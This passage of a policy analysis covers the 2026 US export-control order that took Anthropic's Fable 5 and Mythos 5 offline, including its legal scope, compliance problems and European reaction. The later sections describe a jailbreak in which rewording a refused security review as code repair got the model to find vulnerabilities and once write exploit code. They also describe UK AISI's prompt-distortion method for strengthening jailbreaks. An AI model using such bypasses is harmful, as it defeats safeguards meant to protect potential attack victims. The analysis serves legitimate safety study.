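The letter also did not mention the jailbreak, and Gizmodo noted that it left out cybersecurity and Andy Jassy's conversations with officials. Anthropic therefore had to describe the government's concern in its public statement as the company's own "understanding". David Sacks's assurance that the control would be lifted once Anthropic fixed the flaw appeared only on social media, not in the letter.

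Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about these gaps on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get a licence or have the requirement lifted, how long a decision would take and who in the administration would make it. The directive, which Bloomberg had published two days earlier, did not make clear what would satisfy the government.

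### Four people who want to use Fable 5

Suppose Fable 5 had stayed online after the letter arrived, and four people wanted to use it the next morning. The table follows the government's apparent interpretation that using the model through Anthropic's servers counts as receiving it.

| Person | Covered? | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A US citizen in Ohio | No | None: not a foreign person, and the model stays in the United States |
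| A permanent resident in Texas | No | None: a green-card holder is not a foreign person |
| A Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic in San Francisco | Yes | Deemed export to Canada |
| A French developer in Paris | Yes | Export to France |

The directive's coverage depended on permanent residency and location as well as citizenship. The permanent resident in Texas could use Fable 5 freely even if she held only a Brazilian passport, though many people would call her a foreign national. The Ohio citizen would lose that freedom by logging in from a hotel in Paris, because the letter covered "any destination worldwide" as well as any foreign person, and that sentence made no exception for Americans abroad. Anthropic's summary mentioned only foreign nationals and omitted the restriction on destinations.

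Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a release to the Canadian engineer is a deemed export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which is Canada. If she later became a British citizen, releases to her would count as exports to the United Kingdom, even if she kept her Canadian passport. Anthropic would have needed a licence either way, since the letter covered every country, but its application would have had to name the correct country.

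She is also the person the letter most clearly covers. The developer in Paris only exchanges text with the model, but an engineer at Anthropic may work directly with its weights. Harvard Law Review called access to the weights "probably a technology release", so she might need a licence even if the letter were read to exclude ordinary users. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, warned that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

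Serving the developer in Paris would usually be an export from the United States to France, but it might be a re-export if Anthropic served him from a data centre in Ireland. The letter covered both, so the distinction would make no practical difference.

Anthropic, not either of them, would have to apply for a licence. For a deemed export, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for a lot of personal data about the people concerned, including their citizenship and country of origin. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* quotes one employer's worry that employment rules did not allow it to ask its staff for this.

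Under § 744.22, Anthropic would also have to include in the application everything it knew about the military-intelligence use or user of the item. It would normally have nothing to report about an engineer on its own staff or a web developer in Paris. The application would then go to the other departments, and ECRA would require the Commerce Secretary to consider any information from the Director of National Intelligence about a threat to national security.

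BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses them unless there is a good reason to make an exception. That policy makes sense when the likely customer is the GRU, but for the engineer and the developer it would have made the licence requirement close to a ban. Lutnick could presumably have told BIS to be more generous, but Anthropic had no assurance that he would. Scale was also a problem, because individual licences suit a company with a list of known customers, and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

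Even the Ohio citizen's use could raise a question if her employer had built Fable 5 into its own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a deemed export could occur when a foreign colleague used such a tool, or when a company system automatically passed that colleague's request to the model. Anthropic would see only a request from an American business. The firm advised its clients to find out which of their tools called the two models and who could use those tools.

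### No order for a general shutdown

The government's letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Fable 5 to citizens and permanent residents in the United States without asking permission. They lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from the users it had to exclude. People often describe the episode as the government ordering Anthropic to shut Fable 5 down, but CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) noted that it did not.

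But the shutdown did not surprise the government. When Amodei told Lutnick that the model could not stay available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a reporter's post preserved by Backlist as *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*.

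## Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

Anthropic announced the shutdown in its statement on the evening of 12 June. It said that the directive had arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that, to comply, it was removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Its other models would stay available. Anthropic apologised to customers and, without threatening to go to court, called the episode "a misunderstanding" and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible.

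Anthropic complied, but it disputed that the reported flaw was dangerous and objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It wrote that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be a reason to recall a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably counts everyone who could have used Fable 5, since the model had been out for only three days. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers.

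That would follow if the standard applied to every model, since every usable model probably has some narrow jailbreak. But the official who spoke to Axios that weekend said it applied only to models with Mythos-level ability, so most new models could still have been released. Anthropic's prediction was too broad for June 2026, though it becomes more accurate as other companies' models reach that level.

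### Early reports of a government "kill" order

The first headlines blurred the difference between what the government ordered and what Anthropic did in response. The technology news site The Next Web published three articles in three days, and its description of the order became more accurate.

The first article, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), appeared early on 13 June under a headline about an order to "kill" the models in an unprecedented recall. The text was more careful. Stan wrote that the government had demanded an end to access for foreign nationals, and that the models went offline for everyone because Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign from domestic users in real time. Anthropic gave the same explanation on 30 June. Stan also wrote that this appeared to be the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. That claim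 has held up, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig likewise called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Stan was wrong, however, that the directive cited a reported jailbreak, which the letter did not mention.

Late on 13 June, the site followed the Wall Street Journal in naming Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as the source of the concerns. Constantin wrote that these concerns had led the government to force a shutdown "for every customer", which again failed to distinguish the order from its effect. Later reporting supported the claim that Jassy had raised the flaw with officials, but suggested his role was smaller, because other companies had also called and some officials already wanted controls on Mythos.

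By 15 June the site was reporting the order and the shutdown as separate events. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, wrote that Washington had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals and that the company had disabled the models worldwide. This was as accurate as a report could be before the letter was public, though it left out the restriction on destinations, which people outside the government and Anthropic had little chance of knowing about.

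The "kill" headline misstated the order's text but was fairly close to what officials wanted, since they had spent Friday trying to get both models withdrawn.

### Why Anthropic could not separate its users

To keep serving the people the directive did not cover, Anthropic would have needed to know whether each user was in the United States and whether they were a foreign person under the export rules. It could estimate users' locations but had almost no information about whether they were foreign persons.

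An internet address gives a rough location, but a VPN can disguise it by passing traffic through a computer somewhere else. Payment details show where someone banks. Neither shows citizenship or immigration status. A German student in Boston with an American phone number and bank card looks the same as her American classmates, even though the directive covered only her.

Business customers made the problem harder because Anthropic usually can't tell who is behind each request from a company's account. Greenberg Traurig noted that the user might be a contractor or someone at an affiliate, and that some requests come from autonomous agents.

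Customers could also buy access to Fable 5 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, each of which has its own accounts and billing. The cloud company, not Anthropic, dealt directly with these customers, who might be running services for customers of their own. Anthropic could not have checked the end users without help from every company in between. Amazon Web Services confirmed that it had revoked access for all users in all regions, according to the French AI news site ActuIA.

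Anthropic might have managed all this with a few months' notice, but the directive took effect at once, and users lost Fable 5 within five hours. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic said it cut off everyone because the order applied immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Lutnick had also threatened penalties, so any foreign user who still had access could have put the company at legal risk.

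### Whether a US-only service was possible

The phrase "in real-time" leaves open whether Anthropic could have checked its users more slowly, and the company had several ways to try. The delays in the table are rough estimates, not figures from Anthropic.

| Approach | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections from outside the United States | Hours or days | Misses foreign persons in the country and people using VPNs |
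| Ask users to declare their status | Days | Depends on users telling the truth |
| Check passports, green cards or similar documents | Weeks | Shuts out eligible people without the documents, and verified users can share accounts |
| Serve only American organisations that screen their own staff | Weeks | Leaves Anthropic depending on each customer's controls |

Blocking users by location would have been the quickest option, and Anthropic already had similar restrictions for some countries. It prohibits access to its products from within China (Fortune, 2026). But the directive covered foreign persons "wherever located", so a location block would have left Anthropic in breach whenever a foreign student in Boston opened the app.

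Asking users to tick a box declaring that they were citizens or permanent residents, and relying on their answers, would have been almost as quick. But the order's stated purpose was to keep the models from foreign military intelligence services, whose staff would readily lie. BIS might have accepted such a system for low-risk users after some discussion, but Anthropic had no way of getting that assurance on a Friday evening.

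Verifying accounts would have been the most serious attempt, but also the slowest, because Anthropic would have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people, many of them without a passport, and keep those documents secure. A driving licence would not have been enough, since foreign residents can hold one too. Verification also only establishes who opened an account, so a colleague could still have used it.

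Narrower compliance would have been easier with Mythos 5 than with Fable 5. Mythos 5's users belonged to a limited number of organisations that Anthropic had vetted, so the company could have asked each American organisation to name a team of citizens and permanent residents. Some, such as defence suppliers, are used to screening staff for export control. Large technology companies employ many engineers on visas and would have found it more disruptive. Mythos 5 came back for a set of American organisations on 26 June, before Fable 5 came back for anyone, which gives some support to the idea that access by organisation could work. However, the government made that possible by relaxing the licence requirement, so it does not prove that Anthropic could have met the original one.

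Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, wrote of the "practical impossibility" of offering the models only to Americans. That was true on the night of 12 June, at least for Fable 5, but it is probably too strong a claim if Anthropic had several weeks to build a verification system. Anthropic had little reason to build one, though. It hoped to resolve the dispute quickly, and a new classifier that satisfied the government would restore access for all its customers, not just Americans. A US-only service would also have defied the officials who wanted the models offline, when Anthropic needed their agreement to get the order lifted.

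### Who lost access

Ordinary customers still had Claude Opus 4.8, a reasonable substitute to which Fable 5's safeguards had already been sending blocked requests. Few people could have come to depend on a model within three days. But companies whose software switched to the newest model automatically might have found that part of a product had suddenly stopped working. Greenberg Traurig warned such companies that moving work to another model might first require new tests, or a review of what they had promised their own customers about data.

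The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company lost some of its own staff's help with the models. Axios reported that the effects were immediate because many foreign-born workers there needed access. "Foreign-born" is broader than the legal category, since it includes naturalised citizens and green-card holders, whom the directive did not cover. Among its staff, Anthropic could have applied the order narrowly, because American employers have to record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. It is unclear how much losing the affected employees' help slowed the work on a fix.

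Security teams had the strongest complaint, because an order meant to prevent cyberattacks had taken away Mythos 5, a model intended to help them find flaws before attackers did. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argued that the order did little to stop attackers and handicapped defenders, who find, fix and test flaws every day. She expected Chinese models with fewer safeguards, beyond the reach of American controls, to match Fable 5 within months.

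Defenders were harmed, though perhaps less than this suggests. Organisations in Project Glasswing could probably have gone back to Claude Mythos Preview, which the letter did not name and which, in Anthropic's tests, was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Defenders outside the programme did not have that option. Fable 5 had been their first chance to use a model of this class, although its classifiers blocked much security work.

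The order made no exception for allied governments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that many of them were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China. The UK AI Security Institute was still testing Fable 5's safeguards when the model came out, and the letter had no exemption that would have let it continue without a licence.

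By 22 June, the UK and the EU were both lobbying for exemptions, according to *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* (Chandler, 2026).

### The reaction in Europe

On Sunday 14 June, Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, reported for Euronews that he called these a shared challenge and said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Regnier also said the Commission was looking at the practical consequences for European users. Foo and Bayer (2026), in *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, quoted him as calling the episode a further illustration of why Europe needed to strengthen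 its technological sovereignty, meaning its ability to manage without foreign suppliers.

Bertuzzi's article described an "Americans-only order" that had forced Anthropic to cut off all non-US users. A reader could easily conclude that Americans still had the models, but they had lost access too. The mistake matters because much of the anger in Europe depended on the idea that Washington had kept the technology for itself.

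French politicians from almost every party also responded to the order. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament who has challenged the EU's data transfer agreement with the United States in court, called it a clear case of a "kill switch", a long-standing European term for the fear that Washington might turn off American digital services. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French AI company Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders also called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

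The proposals that followed were mostly about building more in Europe. The European AI Forum, an industry group, wanted an immediate summit on AI sovereignty and said it was not asking for "another strategy process". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published on 15 June, treated the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal and called for an open form of European digital autonomy. The Decoder reported that European experts agreed this was a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next, since Europe's AI companies had fallen behind and the continent lacked large data centres and the power plants to run them.

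### Whether the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis shared much of the anger but thought the kill switch charge was mistaken. By all accounts, officials had first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, Americans included, and the shutdown that followed also affected everyone. He argued that taking the models away from American users made little sense if the aim was to deprive Europe.

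Christakis concluded that the order's focus on foreigners was a by-product of the legal tool the government used. The government seems to have had no quick legal way to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies supply things, not for taking products off the market, and no agency can recall AI software the way regulators can recall a drug. Export controls were available immediately, but they distinguish foreign recipients from domestic ones. The United States drew the same line in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but left Americans free to use it.

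He did not think this excused the order, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not a cybercriminal with American citizenship. He also criticised the failure to notify allies. But he had little patience with Europeans who said they were better off without such models, because European banks and hospitals need the best tools for finding flaws in their own systems. He found the outrage ironic, since a government had restricted a powerful model because its safeguards might fail, and Europe has long favoured that kind of intervention.

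His argument is persuasive for Fable 5. It fits Lutnick's reported remark that the shutdown was the goal, and there is no sign that anyone in Washington was thinking about Europe that Friday. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because officials had worried for weeks about which foreign organisations were getting that model. The restriction on foreigners was probably more than a by-product in that case, although officials were suspicious of links to China, not of European users.

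Christakis's article does not cover the partial reopening on 26 June, when the government first relaxed the order. Only American organisations got Mythos 5 back at that point, while foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait, as did some domestic ones. For a short time, the arrangement resembled the one Europeans had complained about. This suggests that allies could expect to come second when officials had to choose, though it doesn't make the original order an attack on Europe.

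Rostoum drew a harsher lesson for allied governments, that Washington can use access to American AI as a tool of foreign policy, alone and with immediate effect. This is compatible with Christakis's view, because losing a service it depends on harms a country whether or not anyone intended the harm. The American government had the same worry about its own suppliers, and a week before the directive the administration insisted in a national security memorandum that no company should be able to disable an AI system on which the American military depended. Just Security observed that the government had now made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum was supposed to prevent any vendor from doing to the United States.

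### Anthropic's own call for a power to block models

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought Anthropic had for years invited far-reaching controls on frontier models, but he still condemned the order as a serious escalation in the politicisation of AI.

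They could point to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for binding regulation of frontier AI on 10 June, the day after Fable 5 came out and two days before the directive. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now argued that the hacking ability of Mythos Preview had put the risks beyond doubt. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they fly, and wrote that the government should have their release "blocked or reversed" if they failed to meet high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that rivals would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

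Amodei had therefore asked for the government to have the power to take a released model off the market, and hacking was one of the dangers he had in mind. Critics were right about that much. But he had attached conditions:

- A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private body working under government inspection.
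- The government could block a model only in light of that assessment, and only for unacceptable risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The law would include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes similar legislation, which would start with disclosure and outside testing and go as far as letting officials "block or deter" dangerous releases.

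The directive met almost none of these conditions. Lutnick cited no independent assessment. The risk he gave as his reason, use by foreign military intelligence, was not one of Amodei's four areas, although the hacking concern behind it was. He applied the requirement to one company, through a private letter that did not give the facts behind it or a way for Anthropic to contest them. Amodei had also proposed that democracies form a coalition to share AI's benefits and coordinate their rules, with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment directed at adversaries, but the directive treated Canada and France the same way as China.

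Anthropic had already responded to this criticism in its statement of 12 June. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted this done through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order did not follow those principles. Amodei had published these conditions two days earlier, so Anthropic can't have made them up in response to the order. Anthropic kept to this position on 30 June, when its models were about to return, and asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

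LeCun's claim that the warnings helped cause the order is more plausible. David Sacks had used Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos to justify demanding that the company fix every weakness. Officials had heard for two months how dangerous this class of model was, so they were bound to take a report of failing safeguards seriously. But Anthropic's test results and the thousands of flaws its partners found suggest that the warnings weren't exaggerated.

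Anthropic's position is weaker on what should happen before Congress passes a law. Amodei complained in his essay that legislation can take years while AI advances in months, but he did not say what officials should do if they received an urgent warning in the meantime. On 12 June, officials could either ask Anthropic to withdraw the models or use a power that Congress had written for something else. They asked first, and Anthropic most likely said no.

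## The dispute over how dangerous the flaw was

Whether Anthropic was right to keep Fable 5 online that Friday depends on what Amazon's researchers had got the model to do. Most people who argued about the researchers' report in June had not read it. The public knows its contents mainly from Anthropic, a party to the dispute, and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had shown her the report privately.

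### What Amazon's researchers found

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris described how the researchers gave Fable 5 code that they knew to be insecure. Some of it was open-source software with publicly known vulnerabilities, and some was new code in which the researchers had deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused a direct request to check the code for security problems, but it complied when the researchers worded the request as ordinary repair work. They then turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs in several further manual steps.

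A model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Fix this code* that an attacker could therefore use the same process to look for weaknesses. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Fable 5 had identified "a number of software vulnerabilities" and in one case had produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

That exploit code is the most serious part of the finding, and it was missing from the early accounts. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and said that no jailbreak disclosed to it had led to a harmful result. Moussouris wrote only of scripts that test patches. She and Anthropic may have been describing the same output, because a common way to test a patch is to attack the program and see whether the attack still works. Even so, Anthropic's statement did not disclose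 that Fable 5 had written exploit code.

The government's side was even vaguer. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that threatened national security. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, so all of its answers, even harmless ones, come from those weights. The description therefore does not show how dangerous the output was.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

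Anthropic mainly argued that the technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. It said on 12 June that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, it published the results of two comparisons, one on finding the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and the other on reproducing the single exploit demonstration.

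| Model | Developer | Found the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Not named | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not named | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
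| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic wrote that "many less capable models" could find the vulnerabilities and named three as examples, so "Not named" does not mean that a model failed. For the exploit demonstration, Anthropic named all eight models it tested and said that every one had succeeded.

The exploit result is the more striking of the two because, if Haiku and Kimi K2.7 can write the same exploit code, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep that code from anyone. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model that anyone can download, so an American order could not take it away from people already using it.

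Anthropic left out most of what an outsider would need to check these results. It did not give the prompts, the number of trials or the success rates. Without these, a model that "could" reproduce a demonstration may have succeeded every time or only once in fifty attempts. Anthropic also did not say whether it told the models where to look, and the task is much easier when a model is given the faulty lines than when it has to search a whole program. Amazon's researchers had their own comparison, because they had put their requests to Mythos and Opus models as well as Fable 5, but Moussouris did not say how the answers differed.

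An independent test would have helped, and the Commerce Department's CAISI was the obvious body to publish one. But according to Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, the administration told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while Anthropic was carrying out the order. Krikorian, who opposed the shutdown, is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

The results are probably right despite these gaps. Finding vulnerabilities that are already public, or that researchers planted for a test, is unlikely to require an exceptional model. Moussouris, who had read the paper, wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that other frontier models would find the same bugs. Amazon and the government had also seen the evidence and could have contradicted Anthropic.

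More importantly, the comparison covers only the code in Amazon's report. Using known vulnerabilities is a sensible way to check whether a safeguard holds, because the researchers can tell at once whether the model has found them. But it can't show whether the technique would also uncover vulnerabilities that are harder to find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it did not report any test in which Fable 5 was asked to repair code with a vulnerability that only a Mythos-class model could find.

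### The safety margin and the classes of jailbreak

Anthropic also argued that the safeguards had failed where failure did little harm. If Anthropic set its safety classifier to block only requests that were clearly dangerous, small errors would let dangerous requests through. It therefore sets the classifier to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, which means also blocking a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

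Besides narrow and universal jailbreaks, Anthropic recognizes a minor class, in which requests get past the classifiers but fall within the safety margin or sometimes in the ambiguous area just beyond it. It typically rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can't do much else with them, and worries most about universal ones.

Anthropic called the Amazon finding minor, and said the same of every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June. The wider claim is hard to accept, because the jailbreak that UK AISI found before the launch sometimes produced several malicious steps in a row, which goes well beyond probably harmless requests. Perhaps Anthropic was counting only jailbreaks reported after the launch.

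Anthropic's description of the Amazon finding is easier to check, because soon after Fable 5 returned the company published a detailed list of what the classifiers should block. The list divides requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
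| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into systems, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow |

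Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the bottom two rows, but the exploit code does not. Exploit development is high-risk on this list, and Anthropic wrote that "we block the automatic generation of exploits". It made an exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but listed no similar exception for exploits that other models can write. By Anthropic's later standard, Fable 5 had in one case done something its classifiers should have stopped, which looks more like a narrow harmful jailbreak than a minor one. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, the harm was still slight.

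### Moussouris and the open letter

Moussouris knew both bug hunting and export control well. She had created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, and she sat on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She had also helped renegotiate a 2013 export control on "intrusion software" under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on arms and dual-use technology. The control's wording was so broad that it covered the exchanges defenders use to warn each other about vulnerabilities.

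Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The choice may have made things worse with the administration. Kahn relayed an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". The source said it also didn't help that Chris Krebs had vouched for her analysis. Trump had fired Krebs as head of the federal cybersecurity agency after the 2020 election.

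In her view, Amazon's researchers had watched the model do what defenders need it to do, which is help them find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day. She wrote that this help "is not a guardrail bypass". She also thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because any attempt to remove it would make the model worse at repairing code.

Her argument about the harm was stronger than her argument about the bypass. Fable 5 refused to review some code, then in effect reviewed it when the task was described differently, and Anthropic itself called this a bypass. Her real objection was that the classifier should never have blocked the first request. Her prediction about a fix was half right. Anthropic later blocked the technique with a new classifier, but conceded that the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

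Moussouris also signed an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", which security experts sent on Sunday 14 June to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it. More than 80 people signed over the weekend, and SC Media soon counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories included Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos; Abhishek Arya, who founded Google's OSS-Fuzz project for finding bugs in open-source software; and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

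They asked the government to lift the directive. They also wanted any future AI rules to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, to be enforced fairly and transparently, and to impose restrictions only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety. They argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability and which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could all do. They also argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good".

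The first argument is consistent with Anthropic's test results, except that it leaves out the exploit code. The second goes too far, because Anthropic's own tests had shown that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at producing working exploits. Anthropic had also advertised Mythos 5 at launch as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. SC Media reported similar criticism from people in the industry. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, said that statements in the letter contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the directive, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

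Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories had not yet read Amazon's paper. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of how much security professionals valued these models, but it adds little support for what Moussouris and Anthropic had said about the finding.

AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* was more careful. It agreed with Lutnick that guardrails offer limited long-term protection and that determined attackers can get past them, but called this a limitation of all language models, not of Anthropic's in particular. AI Village had helped draft the letter and had run public events at the DEF CON hacking conference to expose weak guardrails.

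Others asked why the government had singled out one company. The R Street Institute argued that officials truly worried about national security would also have restricted GPT-5.5 if the same technique worked on it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be justified, but he wanted clear rules and consistent standards for them. He questioned whether objective security concerns were driving this one (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

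### Whether a small breach pointed to a larger one

The government had a better answer to these critics than its officials gave in public. Anthropic's tests compared the models' outputs, but officials could reasonably worry about what else Fable 5 could produce. A simple exploit is close to the most that anyone can get from Haiku 4.5. But someone who gets the same exploit from Fable 5 has found a gap in the safeguards on a far more capable model, and the next attempt might produce something worse.

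Several facts support this worry. Amazon's researchers bypassed the classifiers within two days of the release, using a request that took little ingenuity, although Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. People were also already trying to reach the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, outsiders had got into the restricted Mythos model in April using information from a data breach. A mistaken shutdown can also be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a hospital. David Sacks put the argument more crudely, writing that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

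Sacks assumed, without showing it, that the bypass gave access to the weapon. The classifiers check requests and answers throughout a conversation, so getting one harmless-looking repair past them does not switch them off. A full attack takes many steps, and the classifiers can catch it at any of them. Before launch, they flagged almost every ExploitBench run, though nobody was trying to evade them in that test. When an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

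The best evidence for the government's worry was UK AISI's work before the launch, in which a jailbreak for single answers grew within days into one for longer tasks. Officials had reason to fear that kind of progression, although it took expert testers using their own method. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the national security think tank CNAS, helps explain how it can happen by describing an attack that UK AISI developed in February. An attacker usually learns nothing from a refusal, because it doesn't show how close the attempt came. UK AISI's method adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts so that some get through, and the attacker then tries to raise the proportion that succeed. A minor gap can therefore be more useful to an attacker as a starting point for a stronger attack than for the answers it lets through.

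But the officials and advisers who explained the order pointed to Amazon's finding, which was weaker evidence. UK AISI's results had been in Anthropic's launch documents since 9 June, and they do not explain why the government restricted only Anthropic's models. According to CNAS, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, within six hours of starting.

An administration official had said that no other company's model reached the bar set by Mythos. This is well supported if the comparison is with Opus 4.8 but doubtful if it is with GPT-5.5. Krikorian cited a UK AISI attack simulation that GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in three. With so few attempts, a difference of one could easily be chance. Mythos 5 was somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, but probably not by enough to justify treating small gaps in Fable 5's safeguards as an emergency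 while accepting a GPT-5.5 whose safeguards had been broken.

Officials may have had evidence they did not publish. At least one company besides Amazon had called them, and Krikorian was inclined to believe the people who had seen the security briefings, even though he thought the shutdown reckless. However, Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and said officials had given the company only "verbal evidence". The settlement also makes secret evidence of a wide breach less likely. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier for the reported technique, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* noted that the classifier left the model's underlying abilities unchanged.

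Amazon's finding was a good reason to investigate quickly. The natural test was to try the technique, with variations, on code containing much harder vulnerabilities and see whether Fable 5 produced anything that GPT-5.5 could not. That should have taken days at most. A US official said the government ran its own tests, but without published results, a larger breach remains only a reasonable suspicion.

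### Scoring the Amazon finding

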